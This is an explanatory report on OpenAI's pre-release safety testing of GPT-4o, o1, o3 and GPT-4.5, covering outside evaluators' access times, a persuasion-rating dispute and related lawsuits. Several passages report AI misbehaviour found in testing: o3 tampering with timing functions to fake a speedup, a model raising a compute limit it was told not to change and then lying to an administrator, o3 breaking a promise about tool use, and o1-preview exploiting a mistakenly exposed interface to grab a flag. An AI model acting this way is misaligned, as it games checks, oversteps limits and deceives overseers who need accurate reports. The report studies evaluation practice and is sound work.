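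Two outside labs, METR and Apollo Research, also did their assessments after OpenAI had released the text version. METR gave GPT-4o 77 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general research, and compared its performance with that of people working under time limits. Apollo Research tested whether the model could reason about itself and about what others believe, abilities it would need to deceive its developers. The model did well when asked about other people's beliefs but poorly when it had to use such reasoning to complete a task. Apollo Research concluded that GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming.

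OpenAI did worse in this respect than it had with GPT-4. METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested early versions of GPT-4 before launch, so its findings could have affected the release, but its results on GPT-4o came too late to affect that model's release.

OpenAI's own results suggest that in most areas the delay did little harm. Its staff gave GPT-4o ten attempts at each of 172 challenges from hacking competitions. The model solved 19 percent of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1 percent at professional level. In 100 attempts it never completed the full set of steps for copying itself and gathering resources.

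The test for biological weapons was more elaborate. Experts and novices answered questions about every main stage of making such a weapon, from the first idea to its release. OpenAI randomly assigned them to use the internet, GPT-4o, or a version it had trained not to refuse dangerous questions. The human evaluators in different cities may have been for this test. The Safety Advisory Group recommended a rating of low risk for biological threats, hacking and autonomy.

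Better methods of drawing out the model's abilities might have raised some of these scores. In the hacking tests, GPT-4o sometimes printed files so large that they filled its context window, the amount of text it can handle at once, and better software might have prevented that. But it failed nearly every professional hacking challenge and every attempt to copy itself, so it was probably far from being able to cause a catastrophe. A few more weeks of testing would probably not have changed OpenAI's decision in those areas.

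At the launch, OpenAI said only that GPT-4o did not score above medium in any risk category. It published the tests and results 87 days later, in August. Outside red teamers were still testing the GPT-4o API at that point, which other companies use to build the model into their own products. OpenAI doesn't say whether they were testing the text version already on sale or features not yet released.

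### The dispute over persuasion

Persuasion was the only category in which GPT-4o came close to a limit. The Preparedness Framework then had four risk levels (low, medium, high and critical), and OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards in place. OpenAI feared that a very persuasive model could help someone spread conspiracy theories or influence voters. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported in 2025 that OpenAI had since removed persuasion from the framework.

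To test written persuasion, OpenAI compared articles and chatbot conversations from GPT-4o with articles by professional writers, and measured how far each changed people's opinions on selected political topics. The model was no more persuasive than the writers overall, but it beat them in three of twelve comparisons. This put GPT-4o just inside the medium range under thresholds OpenAI had set in advance.

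The voice version scored low on persuasion. The study's more than 3,800 participants were all in American states without a competitive Senate race, presumably to avoid influencing a close election. Recordings of GPT-4o shifted opinions 78 percent as much as recordings of people did, and conversations with it shifted them 65 percent as much as conversations with people. A week later, most of the effect had disappeared.

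A source told Kahn and colleagues that, after the launch, one of OpenAI's safety researchers found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed the company's threshold for persuasion. The researcher told co-workers that the model might be high risk. If the researcher was right, OpenAI had released a model that its own rules required it to hold back until further safeguards reduced the risk.

OpenAI rejects this. It told Fortune that it had followed "a deliberate and empirical safety process" and determined that GPT-4o was safe to release, with a medium rating for persuasion. It said the higher ratings came from a methodological flaw in the later tests and did not reflect the model's real risk. It also said that hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely.

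Both sides agree that someone got a higher reading after the launch, and disagree about what it meant. OpenAI may well be right that the reading was flawed, because persuasion is hard to measure and a small change in how researchers choose participants or phrase a question can change the result. But the company has not publicly explained the flaw, so outsiders can't check.

The number of users is a weak argument for a model's safety, because someone a chatbot talks into a false belief is unlikely to notice or complain. Many uneventful conversations would be good evidence that a model doesn't help people build weapons in any obvious way, but they would be little evidence of whether it changes people's minds without their noticing.

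The dispute is also the best evidence that the short schedule mattered. Even if OpenAI is right that the later tests were flawed, its staff could have used a few more weeks to run them before the launch, find the flaw and settle the rating while only employees and testers had the model. Instead, they had to settle it after the release, and the alarming result came too late for the fallback plan to help.

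### What the lawsuits allege about the testing

In August 2025 a couple sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court over the death of their teenage son, who had used GPT-4o. Their lawyers' *First Amended Complaint* (Edelson PC) contains the most detailed allegations about how OpenAI tested the model. It alleges that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, that Altman moved the launch forward to beat Google, and that the company compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. It also alleges that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time for red teaming.

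Much of this comes from the press. Edelson PC attributes the one-week claim to "reports," and its quotations about the party, the failed process and the squeezed timing all appeared in the Post. The firm leaves out the representative's statement that the week was sufficient. It also cites the framework's requirement for specialist evaluators and outside auditors for high-risk systems, but doesn't mention that OpenAI had not rated GPT-4o as high-risk.

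The couple also allege that OpenAI had scheduled months of evaluation and had originally planned a later launch, which neither the Post nor Fortune reported. They say Altman refused to allow more time, but Fortune's source named Murati. She could have been passing on Altman's decision, but Edelson PC offers no document or witness showing this. The couple make these claims "upon information and belief," a legal phrase for things that people believe to be true but don't know at first hand. They are also suing ten unnamed employees whom they accuse of authorising the shortened tests, which suggests that their lawyers did not yet know who had made the decisions.

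The lawyers also point to departures from OpenAI, but they are weak evidence about GPT-4o. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, resigned the day after the launch, but he had been absent from the company since November 2023. William Saunders, a research engineer who complained of "rushed and not very solid" safety work, left in February 2024, before the final tests. Jan Leike, who led a safety team with Sutskever, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." His complaint is consistent with the reports, but it was about OpenAI's culture in general.

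One argument in the complaint uses OpenAI's own test results rather than press reports. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it also published new results for GPT-4o. On handling requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100 percent in single-prompt tests and 73.5 percent in tests with several rounds of conversation. Edelson PC infers that OpenAI had originally tested the model almost entirely with single prompts, although people normally use it in conversation. On the day the couple sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

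This criticism is more serious than the one about the single week, but it concerns how OpenAI tested the model, not how long. OpenAI could have repeated single-prompt tests for six months and got the same perfect score. The later score may not describe the original model, because OpenAI had changed GPT-4o since its launch, including in a bad update in April 2025. OpenAI's outside red teamers also held conversations of several rounds in 2024, although mostly to test voice. The complaint is therefore stronger evidence that OpenAI lacked an adequate routine test of longer conversations than that nobody had tried them.

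Many more lawsuits followed, and by February 2026 a San Francisco judge had coordinated 13 of them, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen in July and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more.

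State governments have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and the attorneys general of eight more states on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, and also allege that it moved from one release to the next without enough testing. The eight states have the same lawyers, and their complaints have long passages in common, so they are better treated as one account than as eight.

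OpenAI is contesting the litigation. In a related federal case, it argued that the judge should halt or dismiss the suit because it was too similar to one in state court. The judge refused, Courthouse News reported in *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, but he ruled on whether both cases could proceed, not on how OpenAI tested GPT-4o. OpenAI told the press in 2024 that it did not cut corners on testing and that it determined the model was safe before releasing it.

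The San Francisco cases were continuing in early December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, and they could last for years. If they get far enough for the families' lawyers to obtain OpenAI's internal messages and test schedules, those records could show who set the launch date, whether the company had planned a longer evaluation, and which tests it had not finished by 13 May.

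## Was o1 released before its testing was complete?

Outside testing of o1 was incomplete when OpenAI released it, according to the testers. OpenAI launched o1-preview and a smaller model, o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, four months after GPT-4o, and the full o1 on 5 December. METR, an outside tester, tested a version of o1 before each launch and both times could not determine how capable the model was.

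The evidence about OpenAI's internal testing is weaker. One anonymous source said staff had objected to the September launch. After the December launch, a pseudonymous social media poster, apparently from inside OpenAI, said the company had run some of its tests on an earlier checkpoint than the one it released.

### A new kind of model to test

The o1 models write out a long chain of thought before answering, which OpenAI hides from customers and replaces with a summary. They perform better when they use more computing power to reason, so their test scores depend partly on how much reasoning the testers allow. Testers also had to adapt software built for models that answered immediately.

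The new models were also better at finding ways around a test. In one of OpenAI's hacking tests, a version of o1-preview without safeguards had to break into a program on another computer and read a secret text called a flag. A bug had stopped the target program from starting. The model scanned the network to find out what was wrong and came across a control interface that OpenAI's staff had left open by mistake. It used the interface to find the broken target and tried to repair it. When that failed, it started a new copy of the target with a command that printed the flag.

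OpenAI considered this harmless, but also described it as an example of a model gathering extra resources to reach its goal. A scoring program that only looks for the flag would count this as a successful break-in. Finding out what happened requires someone to read the record of the model's actions, which takes much longer than adding up scores.

### METR's ten days with o1-preview

METR had about ten days to evaluate o1-preview and o1-mini before the launch. This was an improvement on GPT-4o, which it evaluated only after OpenAI had released the text version. It used two sets of tasks, one on acting autonomously and one on AI research. It ran the models as agents, using software that carries out a model's commands on a computer and returns the results.

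The researchers spent a few days adapting this software to the new models, and the scores rose substantially. Even then, METR found that neither model did better than the best public model it had already evaluated. But METR could not confidently set an upper limit on what the new models could do, because they reasoned and planned well, a little work on the software had already helped a lot, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

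The rise in scores is the most important of these reasons. If further work on the software makes little difference to the scores, testers can be fairly confident that they are near the model's limit. METR's access ended while the scores were still improving, so its last score is weak evidence of where they would have levelled off. METR had about a week and a half, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) says that outside evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack time to build custom software or to repeat failed tests.

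Apollo Research also tested o1-preview before the launch and concluded that the model had the basic abilities needed for simple scheming, which here means secretly working towards a goal that the testers had given it. Apollo had prompted the model to misbehave, so the result doesn't show how it would normally behave.

OpenAI's outside red teamers tested versions of the models at different stages of training and with different safeguards. They wrote most of their jailbreaks for earlier versions, and OpenAI then tried the same prompts on o1-preview. This shows whether the old attacks still worked, but it's weaker evidence of how well o1-preview would resist attacks designed for it.

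### The staff who thought o1 was not ready

Kahn and colleagues report that the September launch caused friction among OpenAI's senior executives. Most of the details come from one source, who said Altman wanted to release o1 as a product almost as soon as OpenAI had trained it. Some staff thought the model was too inconsistent and not safe enough. Many of the teams under Murati, the chief technology officer, were convinced that it wasn't ready and that nobody had really shaped it into a product, but OpenAI's leaders overruled them.

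According to the source, Altman wanted o1 released quickly to show potential investors that OpenAI's models were still ahead of its competitors'. OpenAI was trying to raise up to $7 billion in a deal that would value the company at $150 billion, and it was still trying to complete that deal when Fortune published the story on 1 October. The timing fits the source's explanation but doesn't prove it, and Altman could have had other reasons to want an important new model released quickly.

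Only some of these complaints were about safety. The source said "some" staff thought the model wasn't safe enough, while "many teams" objected that it wasn't ready or properly finished as a product. The source didn't name any safety test that OpenAI had skipped or cut short, and gave no number of days. But for GPT-4o, Fortune reported that OpenAI had not fully finished or verified its safety testing by launch day. The o1 story is therefore weaker evidence of incomplete testing, although o1 was the more capable model.

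The most specific claim is that OpenAI's post-training team was still refining o1 when the article came out, nearly three weeks after the launch. The source said the company normally finishes post-training before releasing a model. Because post-training also teaches a model what to refuse, this could mean OpenAI released o1-preview before finishing its safety training.

It could also mean only that the post-training team was working on the full o1, which OpenAI was still preparing after releasing a preview. The team would have had that work whether or not the preview was ready, and the source may not have distinguished between the two versions.

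OpenAI had done some safety training by September. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger thezvi reviews the company's published results, in which o1-preview did better than GPT-4o on a set of difficult requests that a model should refuse. GPT-4o was the only model in that comparison to score below 90 percent. These results don't show that the training was finished, but they make the more alarming interpretation less likely.

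OpenAI answered Fortune's questions about o1 with a statement from two members of its board's safety committee: Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Paul Nakasone, a former director of the US National Security Agency. They said that the release "demonstrated rigorous evaluations and safety mitigations" and that OpenAI had delivered o1 safely. A spokesperson said the company disagreed with many of the article's characterisations, without saying which, and that OpenAI's rapid change from a research lab into a global company "requires growth and adaptation."

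Kolter and Nakasone were in a better position than most people to know what tests OpenAI had done, and unlike the source, they put their names to their statement. But the parts of it that Kahn and colleagues report are very general and don't cover how long the testing took, whether staff had objected, or whether post-training was continuing. Both sides could be right, since OpenAI could have run rigorous tests on o1-preview and still released it against the advice of staff who wanted more.

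### METR's evaluation of the full o1

METR also had an early checkpoint of the full o1 before its December release. After the researchers adapted their software to the checkpoint, it did about as well as people given two hours per task. METR again refused to treat this result as an upper limit on the model's abilities, for reasons that thezvi quotes from the system card.

METR judged that about 70 percent of the failures it saw were probably spurious, for example because the model had used a tool incorrectly. It also did not know which tool-use format OpenAI had trained the model on. o1 had also solved one reasoning task that METR had never seen a public model solve.

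METR's definition of a spurious failure is broad, so the 70 percent may include problems that were hard to fix. One of its researchers later estimated that, with earlier models, a small amount of work could fix about half of such problems. If the same was true of o1, about 35 percent of all its failures had causes that were easy to fix. Fixing them could have raised o1's score a good deal, though the model might still have failed some of those attempts for other reasons.

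A longer test would have helped with some of this. But OpenAI could have solved part of the problem without giving METR more time, by telling it how the model was meant to use tools.

METR published its report on the full o1 on 31 January 2025, according to the dates in METR's *Evaluation reports*. That was eight weeks after o1's launch and the same day OpenAI launched o3-mini, a newer reasoning model. OpenAI had heard from METR before releasing o1, since the o1 system card included a summary of METR's findings, but outsiders had to wait until January for the full account.

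### Which version of o1 did OpenAI test?

When OpenAI released the full o1, readers of its system card noticed that the model did worse than o1-preview on several tests. Roon, a social media user who refers to OpenAI as "we," said the company had run the Preparedness Framework tests on an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions, not on the version it released. It isn't clear that OpenAI had authorised this explanation. Roon wasn't sure why the company had not communicated this better.

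When asked why OpenAI didn't repeat the tests and revise the card, Roon said progress was so fast that the company had to write more of these cards. Roon also said the tests were meant to certify that a model was not dangerous, not to show off what it could do.

This defence doesn't work very well for safety tests, because the released version may be able to do things that the weaker, tested version could not. When a company publishes a weaker version's scores to advertise a model, it loses out, but its customers come to no harm.

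The difference Roon described was in how well the model followed instructions. A model that follows instructions better will often use tools better too, and METR thought mistakes with tools were holding o1 back. OpenAI's tests of hacking and autonomy were therefore among those most likely to give the released version a higher score.

thezvi argues that this defeated the purpose of the card, and that OpenAI might not have tested the model it released in many of the ways that mattered. He asked the company on 11 December which results were for the released model, and had no substantive answer two days later. But he sometimes goes further than his evidence. Roon said that OpenAI had run some of the tests on an earlier checkpoint, while thezvi treats nearly the whole card as being about a different model. He also assumed that METR had tested the final o1. METR had in fact tested neither that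 version nor o1 pro, a version that spends more computing on each answer.

The earlier checkpoint also did badly on some safety tests. It did substantially worse than earlier models in the series on StrongReject, which measures how well a model resists the most effective known jailbreaks. OpenAI may have fixed this before the release, but thezvi couldn't tell from the card.

OpenAI rated o1 as medium risk for persuasion and for biological and other weapons of mass destruction, and as low risk for hacking and autonomy. thezvi thought the model might deserve a medium rating in more areas, but he would have been surprised by a high one. A medium rating did not block a release, so OpenAI would probably still have released o1 even if tests on the released version had given somewhat higher scores. Failing to test the released version would be a much more serious mistake with a model close to the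 high threshold.

OpenAI was more explicit about o3-mini, which came out eight weeks after the full o1. In the system card, OpenAI said it had used a nearly final checkpoint for red teaming and two persuasion studies with human participants, and the launch version for everything else. It said the two versions differed only by small post-training improvements and judged the earlier results still valid. Outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's account of how small the changes were, but they knew which results might not apply to the launch version.

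### The American and British government tests

The US and UK governments' AI safety institutes also tested the full o1 before its release. NIST announced the US institute's agreement with OpenAI in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* on 29 August 2024, two weeks before o1-preview came out, so the institute had little time to test that model before its launch.

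US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe their time with o1 only as "a limited period of access." Staff first tried their tests on a small set of practice tasks, checked the results for faults, and adjusted the prompts and software. Then they ran the full set, fixed more of the faults they found, and ran it again.

The institutes had an early version of o1 without all the safeguards OpenAI planned to add. It often made mistakes when it used tools or formatted its answers, and they added simple ways for it to recover from errors. They compared it with o1-preview, GPT-4o and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

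| Test | o1 | Best of the other models |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges, ten attempts each | 45% solved | 35% solved |
| UK: hacking tasks for someone technical but not a security expert, ten attempts each | 79% solved | 90% solved |
| UK: hacking tasks for someone new to the security profession, ten attempts each | 36% solved | 46% solved |
| US: improving machine learning programs (100% is the best human result) | 48% | 49% |
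| UK: software engineering | 50% solved | 67% solved |
| UK: general reasoning | 57% solved | 58% solved |

The technical report gives o1's score on the harder British hacking tasks as 46 percent in one place and 36 percent in another. The official summary, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, uses 36 percent. Many of the differences between models are small enough to be due to chance.

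The institutes concluded that o1 was mostly about as capable as the models already on sale, except that it solved three cryptography challenges that none of the others could. This is mildly reassuring about the release, since o1 added little to what a hacker could already get elsewhere. But the UK institute said that it could not assess the full extent of o1's abilities because of limited time and other constraints. It had tried only one type of agent software, and said that better ones probably existed.

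Besides more testing time, a higher message limit might have raised o1's scores. In the US hacking tests, the institute stopped each attempt after 100 messages. o1 was still solving new challenges late in its attempts, when the other models had mostly stopped making progress.

Cost limited the biology tests. On 33 questions about assembling DNA, o1 matched human experts when the institute asked each question 20 times and took the most common answer. The institute didn't do the same for a set of 600 questions about DNA and protein sequences because it would have cost too much.

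The institutes gave OpenAI their initial findings before the launch, so the company could have acted on them. They published the results on 18 December, thirteen days after the launch, and called them preliminary. They also said nobody should take the results as a sign that o1 was safe to release.

### Does the "preview" label make a difference?

The label is a good answer to some of the complaints Fortune reported. OpenAI used it to tell customers to expect an unfinished product, and only paying customers and the company's biggest-spending developers got access at first. If the main problem was that o1-preview was inconsistent, OpenAI had warned customers, who could decide for themselves whether to use it.

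Calling the model a preview is a much weaker answer to the complaint about safety. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can use a preview just as well as a finished model, and needs only a subscription to get it. If staff were right that o1-preview was not safe enough, the label did not make it safer. Limiting access probably reduced the number of people who tried to misuse it, but OpenAI still needed to know what the model could do.

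OpenAI could have used the preview to improve its testing of the full o1. In the twelve weeks between the two launches, outside developers built software that made o1-preview substantially better at writing code, which was evidence that the tests before launch had underestimated the model. Yet METR and the two governments' institutes still had trouble getting the full o1 to use tools properly, and, if Roon was right, OpenAI still ran its own tests for catastrophic risks on a checkpoint that it did not release.

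## What was reported about testing time for o3 and the other releases of early 2025?

The Financial Times reported on 11 April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups "just days" to test its newest models, compared with several months in the past. Five days later, OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini and said in their system card that METR had worked on them for 15 days. Both accounts can be true, because they may describe different testers and model versions. But METR had even less time with o1-preview and GPT-4.5, so its testing time did not shrink in early 2025.

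OpenAI disclosed much less about some of its other releases that winter and spring. It launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before publishing the tool's system card, and it published none for GPT-4.1.

### The report of 11 April

The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Some people had less than a week for their safety checks on o3, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. One person testing the model at the time called this reckless, a word City AM used in its headline, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*.

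Other outlets broadened the claim as they repeated it. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) describes all eight people as employees or outside testers who themselves now have just days for testing. Investing.com's wording is more cautious and probably safer, since someone can know how a company tests its models without having tested the latest one. Eight sources are a lot for an anonymous story, and it would be hard to attribute their complaints to one person's grudge. But a reader can't tell how many of them had worked on o3 or how many gave a number of days, and only one made the "reckless" remark.

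The claim covers evaluations and the people who run them, but not the months OpenAI spends training a model to refuse harmful requests or the automated tests it runs on earlier versions. Investing.com describes the outsiders only as groups that assess OpenAI's models. City AM adds that some researchers inside OpenAI said the company no longer tested rigorously for the risk of biological weapons.

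City AM contrasts the few days o3's testers had with GPT-4's six months, which included post-training. A fairer comparison is with GPT-4's outside experts, who each spent 10 to 40 hours over several months. A full-time tester can work 40 hours in a week, so some o3 testers may have put in more hours in a few days than some GPT-4 experts did in months. The o3 testers would still have had less time to think of new attacks or to check whether OpenAI had fixed the problems they found.

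When the story came out, OpenAI was preparing to release o3 within the next week but had not set a date, according to Investing.com. The deadline described by the person testing o3 could therefore still have changed. OpenAI released the model the following Wednesday, so the deadline moved little, if at all.

The sources also said OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with competitors. That is plausible, but testers know their own deadlines better than they know why the company's leaders set them.

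### OpenAI's reply

In the reply that The Decoder summarises, OpenAI defended its methods, pointing to automated tests and to checkpoints nearly identical to the released models, but did not dispute the number of days. Johannes Heidecke defended the company's balance between speed and thoroughness. Critics complained that OpenAI had fine-tuned only older, weaker models to look for dangerous abilities. OpenAI answered that no standard requires such fine-tuning, and that it follows best practices and reports its methods openly.

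OpenAI's silence on the number of days is only weak confirmation, since a company might have many reasons not to dispute a figure. Automation is a better answer to concerns about short testing periods for OpenAI's own staff than for outsiders. Employees can rerun tests they built for earlier models, but an outside group may need several days to adapt its software to a new kind of model before it gets a meaningful score, as METR did with o1-preview.

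Miranda Bogen, who leads work on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, accused AI companies of increasingly cutting corners on safety as they raced to release new models. According to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, she was responding to the reports about OpenAI, so her criticism does not independently confirm them.

### How long outside testers had o3

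OpenAI says in its system card of 16 April that METR evaluated earlier checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini over 15 days. METR wrote in its own report, published the same day, that it had done the work in "only three weeks," as quoted in miclchen's compilation of testing times.

The two figures may well be the same, since three working weeks contain 15 working days. If OpenAI meant calendar days, METR may have included time for preparation or for writing up its results. Either way, METR's use of "only" suggests that it considered the period short.

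METR must have started by 2 April to fit in 15 days of work before it published. It had been working on the models for at least nine days when the Financial Times story appeared, so it can't have been one of the testers with less than a week, unless it was waiting for a later version.

It's unclear whether METR tested a later version. OpenAI says in the card that it gave its outside assessors both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, but it mentions only earlier checkpoints when describing METR's work. METR may have received the launch candidates too late to do much with them, or OpenAI may not have given every assessor both.

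The card gives no access time for Apollo Research or Pattern Labs. OpenAI also gave early access to the American and British government institutes. The American institute tested whether the models could help with hacking and biological weapons. The British institute also covered chemical weapons and autonomy, and had an early version of the safeguards. OpenAI doesn't say how long either institute had, and the card's section on outside assessments has no results from them.

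OpenAI gives a length of time for only one of the five organisations, METR. Any of the other four could have had less than a week, or more time than METR.

### What the testers found in that time

METR estimated that o3 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about an hour and a half, and that o4-mini had the same chance on tasks of about an hour and a quarter. METR calls this task length the model's time horizon. Both models did better than any other public model, and better than METR had projected from earlier trends.

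METR also found that o3 tried to cheat in roughly 1 percent of its attempts at tasks, seeking a high score without doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking. On one task, which was to make a program run faster on a graphics chip, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts. For example, it replaced the functions that measured the program's speed so that they recorded an implausibly short time. METR gave attempts that succeeded by cheating a score of zero.

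A model that cheats on tests might also sandbag, or deliberately do badly on them to hide what it can do. METR saw no sign of this in o3's outputs. But OpenAI concedes in its summary of METR's report that sandbagging wouldn't necessarily show in the outputs, and that detecting it reliably will probably require analysis of the model's internal reasoning. More time to read the outputs might therefore not have settled the question.

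OpenAI shared some of its internal test results with METR and helped METR interpret its own results. METR did not think its results showed that o3 posed significant catastrophic risks. But it cautioned that outsiders can offer only limited assurances if they test a model after its training is complete. It suggested testing during development as well, which would require access that a later launch date alone would not have provided.

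In tests that OpenAI also summarises in the card, Apollo Research gave the models a goal and strongly nudged them to pursue it. In one test, the model had 100 computing credits for an urgent job that needed more, and was told not to change the limit. It raised the limit to 500. When an administrator asked about this, the model claimed to have stayed within the original limit and made up another explanation for the job's success. In another test, o3 promised not to use a particular tool in exchange for administrator rights, then used it anyway.

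Apollo found less scheming in the two new models than in o1, and thought it unlikely that either would cause a catastrophe by scheming. But it warned of smaller harms, such as a model misleading a programmer about a mistake and leaving faulty code.

Pattern Labs tested o3 on hacking challenges, and it solved 16 of the 19 easy ones, 7 of the 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. The model sometimes mistook a small setback for a serious failure and abandoned a plan that was working. Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

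None of the three organisations found a reason to stop the release, but METR and Apollo both found misbehaviour that customers would want to know about. Their results suggest that testers can do useful work in a few weeks or less, but can't show what the same testers would have found with more time.

### How close o3 was to OpenAI's limits

OpenAI's tests put o3 closer to a dangerous level than GPT-4o had been, which makes the shortage of time more worrying. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats, an ability that its rules class as "high". It had already given this warning in the system card for deep research, and it expected its models to reach that level soon.

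The Safety Advisory Group decided that o3 was still below the threshold, and several results support this. On multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing, no version of o3 beat the experts' consensus score of 80 percent. On a test of repairing faulty laboratory instructions, only one version beat the median scientist, and that version could browse the web and had no training to refuse dangerous requests. But on OpenAI's longer questions about making biological weapons, the versions that did not refuse scored well enough for OpenAI to say that the test was nearing its limit, the point at which most strong models do well and the test can no longer separate a worrying model from a slightly less worrying one.

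The hacking scores show how quickly the testers' task was changing. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released on 27 February, solved 2 percent of professional-level challenges with 12 attempts at each. Seven weeks later, o3 solved 59 percent under similar conditions. GPT-4.5 was not o3's direct predecessor, because it is not a reasoning model, but a tester who had last examined it would have been poorly prepared for o3.

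OpenAI had also built a harder test, in which the model had to break into a simulated company network and find sensitive data. OpenAI ran the main scenario, an online shop, 30 times in each of three setups. Neither o3 nor o4-mini could complete it alone or with a rough plan as a hint, but both usually succeeded when given part of the solution code. OpenAI took this as evidence that the models could not run such an attack independently, and began building still harder tests.

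### How "days" and "three weeks" can both be true

OpenAI tested o3 at several stages before release, so the testing has no single start date. The company says it ran repeatable tests throughout training and on versions partway through post-training, then ran a final set of automated tests on the launch candidates. Outside red teamers compared answers from several near-final checkpoints of each model with answers from older models, without knowing which model wrote each answer. OpenAI doesn't give dates for any of this testing.

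An employee who had to wait for a launch candidate, or an outside group that OpenAI brought in late, could easily have had less than a week to test, even though METR had been testing an earlier checkpoint for two weeks.

The published accounts don't make clear whether the people who said they had less than a week to test o3 meant the launch version or any version. If they meant the launch version, such a short time was not new, since the only test of GPT-4's launch version that OpenAI has dated came four days before release. If they meant any version, they had far less time than the experts who tested GPT-4.

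OpenAI had some version of o3 for much longer. It presented the model on 20 December 2024, 117 days before releasing it, so a spokesman could have said in April that the company had spent nearly four months with o3. Willison noted during the presentation that the model scored up to 87.5 percent on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which o1 had reached 32 percent.

The o3 model that OpenAI released in April was not the one it had previewed in December. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a puzzle test for AI models, later found that the released version did significantly worse than the preview, The Decoder reports. A lower puzzle score doesn't make a model more dangerous, but the gap shows that two models with the same name can differ a lot, so safety tests of the December version would have been a poor substitute for tests of the April one. OpenAI's claim that its checkpoints were nearly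 identical to the final models can only be about later checkpoints.

OpenAI also hadn't finished reporting on o3 by launch day. On 24 April, eight days after the release, it added a section on the model's chain of thought to the web version of the system card. It may have run the tests for that section before the launch and written them up afterwards.

### o3-mini and deep research

OpenAI publicly called for outside safety testers before it released o3-mini on 31 January 2025. An open call can bring in people the company wouldn't have thought of, which addresses a weakness in its recruitment for GPT-4. But the call shows only that OpenAI wanted more testers, not how long they had or whether they worked on the version it launched.

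OpenAI released deep research in February, weeks before it published a system card describing the tool's safety tests. The card existed by 27 February, because OpenAI cites it in the system card for GPT-4.5. OpenAI could have completed every test before the launch and needed longer to write the document, but outsiders could not check that during those weeks.

METR's dated list of its evaluations is the best outside source on access times for the models before and after o3-mini and deep research, but it has no entry for either.

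### METR's week with GPT-4.5

Six weeks before the Financial Times story reported "just days" of testing, OpenAI (2025) had already said in the GPT-4.5 system card that METR had access to an earlier checkpoint of the model for seven days.

METR used the week for "quick experiments," according to the card. It ran GPT-4.5 in software it had tuned for o1 and estimated a time horizon of about 30 minutes. This placed the model between GPT-4o and o1, as METR had expected from some internal results that OpenAI had shared. METR said that having these results made its conclusions more robust, and it thought that checking a developer's results was a promising method for outside testers. A week may be enough to check whether a company's scores are roughly right, even if it's too short to draw out everything the model can do.

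OpenAI saved time on red teaming too. It tested GPT-4.5 with prompts from its red teaming of o3-mini and deep research instead of having people attack the model directly. It reasonably argued that those prompts still drew unsafe answers from its models often enough to be informative. On the o3-mini set, GPT-4.5 avoided unsafe answers 51 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for GPT-4o and 63 percent for o1.

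However, o3-mini scored only 26 percent. OpenAI says this was to be expected because the red teamers had developed the prompts against that model alone. By the same reasoning, people attacking GPT-4.5 directly would probably have found prompts that worked better on it, so its score of 51 percent probably makes it look safer than it was. By reusing the old attacks, OpenAI could compare GPT-4.5 with earlier models but could not find weaknesses that only GPT-4.5 had.

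OpenAI ran automated tests for catastrophic risks throughout GPT-4.5's training and again on the launched model. Its Safety Advisory Group rated the model as medium risk overall, and the model scored lower than o1, o3-mini or deep research on most of these tests. These results make the lighter testing easier to defend than it would have been for o3.

### Did testing time fall from months to days?

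METR's access can be traced across several launches, using OpenAI's system cards and the dates that miclchen collected. (He compiled them with the help of an AI model and spot-checked the results.)

| Model | Release | METR's testing before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | None |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 12 days |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint |
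| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | 15 days or three weeks, on earlier checkpoints |

METR had more time with o3 than with any earlier model in the table. If METR's access ever fell from months to days, that happened well before 2025. OpenAI also wasn't unusual in having its models tested quickly, since METR did most of its work on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, in a single week.

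The Financial Times report could still be right, because METR is one organisation and may have had better access than others. Outside red teamers had months with GPT-4, and about ten weeks with GPT-4o before its launch. For o3, OpenAI mentions a "red teaming period" without saying how long it lasted. Red teamers' testing time could therefore have fallen from months to days, but no public document confirms it.

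The documents show that OpenAI gave its best-known outside tester between one and three weeks, and that this tester worked on versions other than the released ones. The claims that some people had less than a week to test o3, that employees had too few resources, and that testing had become less thorough rest on eight anonymous sources. These claims deserve to be taken seriously because of the number of sources and because OpenAI, in its reported answer, defended the short schedule without denying it. But they are not precise enough to show how much OpenAI had cut testing time.

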